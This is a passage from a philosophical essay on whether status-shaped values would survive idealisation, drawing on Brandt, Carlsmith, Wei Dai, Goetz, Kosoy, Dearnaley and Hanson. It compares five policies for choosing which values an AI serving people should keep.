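Complete moral scepticism is hard to defend. Katia Vavova argued in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* (2014) that we can't show our moral beliefs to be mistaken without assuming something about what is right or wrong. Someone who says that evolution made us value survival, and that survival has nothing to do with morality, must already have some idea of what morality is about. If we bar all moral assumptions, we can't show that any of our moral beliefs are right, but we learn very little from that, because we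 couldn't show that our beliefs about the physical world are right without assuming something about it either.

The same goes for status. The case against the Roman's approval relied on the claim that a man's rank has no bearing on whether it is acceptable to kill him. That is a moral claim, so a sceptic who has given up all moral claims can't use it. She can still point out that people's disagreements follow their upbringing, but she no longer has that reason for thinking status led the Roman away from the truth.

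Kahane also considers escaping debunking arguments by giving up moral realism. This would protect the belief that pain is bad, but it would also protect the belief that one may favour one's family, and he thinks strict impartiality would then be very hard to defend. Many people might accept that result, but a Roman who gave up realism could defend his fondness for the games in the same way.

### Can we ignore where values came from?

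The remaining reply is to judge a value only by what it recommends, regardless of where it came from. We can see what is wrong with crushing a six-year-old's feet without knowing whether Li Yu's dancer existed. On this approach, the arena is bad because people died in agony for a show, and concern for strangers is good because it relieves suffering. This reply separates the two values more sharply than any other, and it gives up the general claim in step 4 that we should discard whatever is contingent.

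Judging what a value recommends requires a standard. Here the standard is suffering, so the judgment already relies partly on concern for strangers, the value being judged. A Roman with different standards might praise the courage on display and the punishment of criminals, and conclude that the gladiatorial games were excellent.

But he is not completely free to choose his standards. He already thinks it would be terrible for a bear to maul him or his son. If he thinks it is fine for a bear to maul a slave, we can ask what the difference is. He may say that the slave is a slave, and we can ask why that should matter. He might insist that it just does, and then the argument ends in disagreement. But many people who accepted such differences in rank later found that they could not explain them, and some changed their minds.

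Judging values by their content alone also ignores useful evidence. The magistrate who fines labourers twice as much as gentlemen may see nothing wrong with any single fine until he learns of the pattern. Most Romans who enjoyed the games probably saw nothing wrong with them either, and asking where their approval came from might have given them a reason to reconsider.

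## Which values should survive idealisation?

Learning where a value came from may make a person reconsider it, but she still has to decide whether to keep it. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt counted a desire as irrational if it would fade once she had repeatedly and vividly pictured the relevant facts at moments when they could affect her, and as rational if it would not. He called this process "cognitive psychotherapy", although she can do it without a therapist. According to Velleman's *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), she may use the science of her day, other facts that public evidence supports, and logic.

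Brandt tried to keep status out of the process. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, quotes his requirement that the person reflect "without influence by prestige of someone". Brandt also ruled out praise and blame, rewards and punishments, and artificially produced moods. So nobody may tell the woman during the test that great minds love opera. But these rules apply only during the test. If she came to love opera earlier because her teachers admired it, she keeps that love unless some fact weakens it.

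### Does the test remove what culture taught?

Brandt expected the test to remove some desires that people pick up from their culture. Parents and advertisers can teach people to want or avoid things they have never tried. A boy whose family looks down on plumbers may dread becoming one, though he would enjoy the work. If he often pictured what plumbers actually do, his dread might fade. The test works well here because his dread comes from a mistaken idea of the job.

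Brandt's definition of a rational desire works less well on desires that don't rest on a mistake. He admitted that people learn some desires so firmly in childhood that nothing would remove them, and his definition makes those desires rational. Sennett objects that it also makes rational the craving of an alcoholic who can't stop drinking after losing his family and his job. He suggests that three classes might be more natural than two. A desire would be irrational if learning the facts weakened it, rational if learning them created or strengthened it, and neither if learning them had no effect. This seems a better way to treat many status-dependent values. For example, a man might go on respecting judges whatever facts he learned, but that would show only that his respect was hard to change, which wouldn't make it rational.

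The arena is an awkward case for Brandt's test, because the spectators saw the facts about as vividly as anyone could and came back to see more. Seneca thought that watching made him crueller. A defender of the test can reply that the spectators saw a man's wounds but knew nothing of his life, and that they watched among cheering neighbours, whose influence Brandt would exclude. That reply may be right, but nobody can be sure without trying the test.

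The test should strengthen concern for strangers in someone like Carlsmith's Denny, who would rather donate than buy a piano once he pictured the lives he could save. But repetition can also weaken that concern. Nurses who see suffering every day are sometimes less moved by it, so the result may depend on how long the test goes on. An opera lover might lose her contempt for card players after learning how much they enjoy their evenings, but she would probably keep her acquired taste for opera.

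Loeb (1995) places Brandt's proposal among "full-information" theories, which say that what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she knew enough. In another of these theories, the philosopher Peter Railton asks what the fully informed person would want her *ordinary* self to want. The difference matters for status because a fully informed woman might not care what her neighbours thought of her, but she might still want her ordinary self, who has to live among them, to care a little.

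### Would an ideal self still want status?

Carlsmith's ghost, which starts out wanting status and gradually loses interest in it, can give him this kind of advice. In his exchange with Wei Dai, Carlsmith added that the ghost could look for substitutes, such as wondering what imaginary peers would think if they could see it now, or trying to win status for the Joe it had left behind. When it advises Joe, it can take into account that he still wants status and lives among people who judge him.

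Dai saw no reason to imagine his own ideal self this way, and other ideal selves seem just as possible. An ideal self might know everything the ghost knows but stay in society, want status as much as ever, and use its knowledge to get more. Carlsmith answered that each person decides where to put the ideal self.

They also disagreed about moral realism. Carlsmith thinks its strongest form is probably false, partly because realists can't explain why people's moral beliefs would match facts that lie outside nature. Dai considers this only weak evidence against realism, because there may be an explanation that people aren't yet clever enough to find.

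Dai therefore suggested that idealising subjectivism may be a placeholder until someone works out what morality really is. Few people would now define mathematical truth as whatever an idealised version of themselves would believe, but that might have been a reasonable definition when people understood mathematics less well. Carlsmith used to find this idea attractive, because careful reflection is the best anyone can do whichever theory is true. He still has some sympathy for it, but he now doubts that "careful reflection" refers to one definite process.

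### Who chooses the idealisation?

Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns people into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. If she should value what her ideal self would value, then whether she should become an egoist depends on whether that self has read the book. "Full information" seems to include the book, but to her it looks like brainwashing, and she would come to see it as enlightening only after reading it.

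The order in which people learn things may also matter. In another of Carlsmith's examples, you meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics and cryptocurrency, and move to Delaware with her. Soon you are reading Seneca and spending your evenings with libertarians. If chance meetings can have such lasting effects, two versions of a person could know all the same facts and still value different things.

A subjectivist could try to decide which values to keep by asking what kind of person someone wishes to be. Carlsmith's Harriet wants her co-worker to fail and suffer, and she wishes she didn't want this. Most readers will side with the wish. Carlsmith points out that the wish is only another desire, so the subjectivist has to explain why it should overrule the first one. A further problem, if Byrnes is right about Approval Reward, is that people tend to wish for the desires their friends admire. Harriet's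 spite would presumably shock her friends. If she had grown up among people who admired revenge, she might have wished she were more spiteful.

Asking the ideal self to choose the process doesn't help either. If somebody brainwashed Joe into caring only about paperclips, the new Joe would probably approve of the brainwashing, since it led him to what he now thinks is most important.

Carlsmith concludes that no imagined self has the final say. When a friend was upset that his own ideal self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, Carlsmith thought the friend was free to reject such a self. He treats ideal selves as advisers, and he trusts a fairly ordinary ghost version of himself more than "galaxy Joe", a version with a brain the size of a galaxy and an ideal world he can't understand. He can still say that torturing cats would be a mistake for him, because none of his remotely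 plausible ideal selves would want to do it, even if they disagree about much else.

If Carlsmith is right, step 4 rests on a choice rather than a discovery about idealisation. Someone who says that idealisation removes contingent values has chosen a process that removes them. She may have good reasons for her choice, such as a hatred of snobbery. But a Roman who doesn't hate snobbery can choose a different process, and she can't accuse him of idealising himself incorrectly.

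### Can everybody have status?

A separate problem is that even if every ideal self kept the desire for status, not everyone could satisfy it. Phil Goetz argued this in *Human values differ as much as values can differ*, a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong. When he read the memoirs of two Hollywood figures, George Hamilton and Robert Evans, it seemed to him that some of the rich people in them wanted to have things and others wanted to be above other people.

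Goetz called a value "positional" if it is about how a thing ranks against others of its kind. For example, a man who wants the longest yacht can be happy only if everyone else's is shorter, while a man who loves his yacht for its beautiful lines can be happy in a harbour full of beautiful yachts.

Goetz thought some people want status for its own sake, contrary to the reply that people want it only for what it brings them. These people could use their standing to get other things but would rather keep enjoying it. He was asking what an AI meant to give people what they value should do. If the AI retrained these people to want something else, it would be changing their values instead of serving them.

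A more hopeful reply is that there can be many rankings. One of Goetz's readers suggested that one person could have high status as a pianist, another as an engineer and a third as a chef. Some simple arithmetic shows how much this could help. On a single ranking, the average person is always in the middle, at the 50th percentile. Suppose instead that there are *k* rankings, that a person's place on one has nothing to do with her place on the others, and that she cares only about her best place. The average best place is then *k*/(*k* + 1) of the way up:

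| Number of rankings | Average person's best place |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50th percentile |
| 2 | 67th percentile |
| 5 | 83rd percentile |
| 10 | 91st percentile |

Status is spread less evenly in real life, because people who are good at one thing are often good at others. People also see some rankings as more important than others. The best left-handed pitcher in a minor baseball league knows that there is a major league. Another reader doubted that even a champion at an online game is fully content with being the best at it.

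Readers also suggested giving everyone artificial inferiors. If these inferiors were conscious, they would suffer the low status that everyone else had escaped. If they weren't, their admiration would be as empty as the happiness of Alfred's robot puppy, and many people would stop wanting it once they knew this.

Wanting respect is different from wanting *more* respect than others get. A woman's neighbours can think well of her even if they all think equally well of one another, but they can think her the best person in the street only if they rank everyone else below her. An ideal self could therefore keep the wish for respect with little harm to anyone. People also often gain prestige by being useful, so they may do a lot of good in seeking it, whereas nobody can have dominance unless someone else submits.

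Nobody knows how much people would give up for high rank. Goetz guessed that 75 per cent of people today would say they would rather have been a king in 4000 BC. But he had no survey to go on, and he saw at most a 50 per cent chance that the true figure was between 25 and 95 per cent.

We have better reason to think that the desire for status itself is not an accident. *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* points out that this desire has carried over well into modern life. People still recognise status and pursue it, whether it comes from money, technical skill, military success or academic citations.

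### Five policies

If Carlsmith is right that people have to choose how to idealise, they need some policy for choosing. These are five possibilities, with rough results for the three test cases:

| Policy | Killing in the arena | Ranking learned pleasures higher | Concern for strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything and bargain | Could continue in private | Everyone ranks as they like | Kept, as one wish among many |
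| Remove the influence of status | Mostly dropped | Weakened | Uncertain |
| Keep what is universal or evolved | Not clearly ruled out | No verdict | Weak support |
| Keep what helps a culture last | Depends on its effects | Depends on its effects | Depends on its effects |
| Postpone the choice | Stopped for now | Left open | Urgent when lives are at risk |

### Keep everything and bargain

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, described a policy of this kind in the comments on *Morality is Scary*. She was the reader who told Dai that status competition determines only which values people pretend to have. Since she thinks people's real values are largely fixed, she would rather satisfy them than correct them. She imagines an AI that gives each living person a private utopia, as isolated from the others as that person wants.

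The AI would work out the terms in stages:

1. It assumes that everyone will die if there is no agreement, because somebody would otherwise build an AI that kills everyone. Any acceptable deal must therefore be better for each person than death.
2. It finds a first deal that ignores people's wishes about how others live. To do this, it treats each person's wishes as if everyone else's experiences were already exactly as that person would like. A man who wants nobody anywhere to have gay sex therefore gets no say over strangers.
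3. It then finds a second deal that takes all wishes into account, with the first deal as the fallback. Suppose Alice's utopia contains something that horrifies Bob but means little to her, and his contains something that horrifies her but means little to him. They can agree to remove both.

The result also depends on the bargaining rule. A rule devised by the mathematician John Nash picks the deal with the largest product of everyone's gains. If a change cut one hated man's gain to a thousandth of what it was and raised the gain of each of his 1,000 enemies by 1 per cent, the product would be about 21 times as large, so Nash's rule would favour the change. Kosoy thought the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule looked better. It roughly makes the smallest share as large as possible, which protects the hated man.

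A Roman could not put existing people in his private arena without their consent, but the AI could create new people for him. Kosoy accepted that someone might fill a utopia with low-status people to lord over, and that this could be bad, but said she far preferred it to human extinction.

Only people who are alive when the AI starts take part in the bargain. Those who care about strangers could try to protect the new victims in the second round, but they might have to offer the Roman something in return. The policy's greatest drawback is that the people who die in his arena would again have no say in what happens to them. Kosoy answered that existing people's wishes already include wishes for those who come later. That helps only if enough existing people care strongly enough to make concessions for them.

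Dai also objected that each person would have a reason to claim that a tolerable deal was worse than death, in the hope of a better one. If enough people did this, there might be no deal that everyone claimed to accept. Kosoy admitted that her answer, giving everyone an AI "lawyer", was not very satisfactory.

### Remove the influence of status

None of these writers proposes removing all influence of status, but Brandt's ban on prestige and Carlsmith's ghost would both remove some of it. The simplest way to remove all of it would be to imagine people's ranks swapped and keep only the approvals that stay the same.

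After idealisation, a spectator would no longer accept the deaths of slaves but might still approve of executing murderers. A music lover would still value Bach but be less sure that Bach is better than card games. Whether concern for strangers would survive depends on how much people naturally care about those outside their own circle.

As with Smith and Windham on hunting, finding a double standard doesn't settle which way to correct it. A Roman could make his views consistent by deciding that it was fine to throw senators to the bears too. Few Romans would have done so, but that is because they cared about senators, not because the method ruled it out.

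Nobody has ever met a person whose values were unaffected by status, and such a person might be much worse than the rest of us. In late 2025 Byrnes argued that Approval Reward is a large part of why people don't pursue their goals ruthlessly. If so, a magistrate who lost Approval Reward might stop fining labourers twice as much as gentlemen, but might also start taking bribes from both.

A narrower version avoids some of this danger by removing the influence of status only where people already think that rank shouldn't matter. The magistrate would lose his double standard and keep his wish to be thought honest. But this version wouldn't correct a Roman who sincerely believed that slaves' lives were worth less.

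### Keep what is universal or evolved

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, has proposed that evolutionary psychology could define "human values" better than Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition does. He defines them as the preferences that nearly everyone shares because they evolved. These include a sense of fairness, a horror of incest, and a liking for flowers, seashores and mild weather. His definition usually leaves open the questions people disagree about.

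Dearnaley makes an exception for disagreements that follow a pattern. Suppose people who grow up in dangerous societies reliably care more about holding the group together and less about individual freedom. If evolution produced this tendency, he would count it as a human value that is conditional on danger. Two societies could then have different values without either set being accidental.

An advantage of this policy is that researchers can investigate what people share, whereas philosophers have argued about moral truth for centuries without agreeing. But it doesn't settle whether poetry is better than sweets, and it doesn't clearly rule out gladiatorial games. People evolved to dislike unfair treatment of their own group, but crowds in many societies have enjoyed watching outsiders die.

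Concern for strangers is the hardest case. A critic told Dearnaley that evolution would favour loyalty to one's own tribe, and that concern for all human beings was "a late and strange development". Dearnaley replied that people also evolved the ability to notice when an old habit no longer works. In a world of eight billion people with nuclear weapons, he thinks people would be wise to treat the whole species, together with its pets, as one tribe. His argument gives a good reason to avoid nuclear war, but it gives Denny much less reason to save a child from malaria, since the child's death would endanger nobody in Denny's country.

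The policy would also keep the desire for status, which is among the most widespread human desires. Competition for status could then keep creating new values of the kind that worried Dai. More generally, evolution spread whatever feelings helped people leave descendants, good or bad. Anyone who adopts this policy therefore needs a further reason to keep parents' love for their children but reject hatred of the neighbouring tribe.

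### Keep what helps a culture last

The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 2024 that the shared values of modern societies are drifting in harmful directions. He says the world once had a huge number of small cultures that changed slowly, and war, famine and disease destroyed many of those with damaging customs. Now much of the world's elite shares a single culture, few societies collapse because of their values, and those values can change greatly within a lifetime.

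A simple model shows why weaker selection would matter. Suppose a value moves one step up or down at random in each generation. After 100 generations it will typically be about 10 steps from where it started, and it will tend to drift further. If selection also pulls it a tenth of the way back towards a workable level each generation, it will typically stay within about 2.3 steps of that level. Hanson claims that the pull has weakened while the steps have become larger.

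Falling birth rates are his main evidence. He expects populations to shrink and innovation to slow down, while closed religious groups with large families, such as the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews, grow until they replace the present mainstream. But people may also have fewer children because of housing costs, contraception or better jobs for women, and none of these explanations requires values to have drifted at random. The growing groups may also change, or more of their children may leave.

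Under this policy, the result for each test case depends on how the value affects the society that holds it. Romans held gladiator shows for more than six centuries, so the shows can't have destroyed Rome quickly. If years of education lead people to have fewer children, a love of learned pleasures might count as harmful. Concern for strangers might help a society by making people trust one another, or weaken it if people gave away what their own children needed.

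Whether a value helps a society survive is a poor test of whether it is good. If historians proved that killing slaves for entertainment had helped Rome to last, hardly any reader would start to approve of it. Carlsmith's 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* raises a related worry, that people who care about good things might lose out to rivals who care only about gaining resources and power. Someone who shares Hanson's concern can reply that values can't guide anybody once the people who hold them have died out. That is a reason to help good values last, but it doesn't show that whatever lasts is good.

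### Postpone the choice

Dai would rather wait before deciding which values to keep. He says he doesn't know what his values are or should be, but sees a serious chance that the answer is something like utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much well-being as possible. He wants a world that won't be a huge disappointment whatever he eventually concludes. Private utopias don't reassure him, because a utilitarian might find that they had wasted nearly everything the universe could offer. He would prefer people to understand better how philosophy makes progress, and to build AI that helps them do philosophy well. A list of problems he published in late 2025 still included both how competition for status magnifies arbitrary values and how some desires, such as the desire for status itself, can't be satisfied by everyone.

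Someone who wants to keep her options open has a reason to stop the arena games now. She can resume them if she later decides they were fine, but she can't bring back the men killed in the meantime. Similarly, Denny can buy his piano next year, but the children he could have saved will be dead by then. There is less hurry to decide about learned pleasures, although some of those choices are also hard to reverse. Opera singers train for years, so a society that stopped paying them might struggle to revive opera later.

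So postponing the choice favours whatever would be hard to recover, including human lives. A Roman who thought nothing of value was lost when a slave died would not see the death as closing off an option, and this policy gives him no reason to change his mind.

Somebody also has to hold power while everyone else reflects, and many people may not want to reflect at all. One reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that people who are unsure of their values have the most to gain from further reflection. Someone with firm convictions could lose something she thinks worth fighting for if she hands the decision to a process she doesn't understand. Carlsmith agreed that caution about such processes is often reasonable. An abolitionist in 1800 who agreed to wait until philosophers had settled the nature of morality would never have acted to free slaves, because philosophers still haven't settled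 it.
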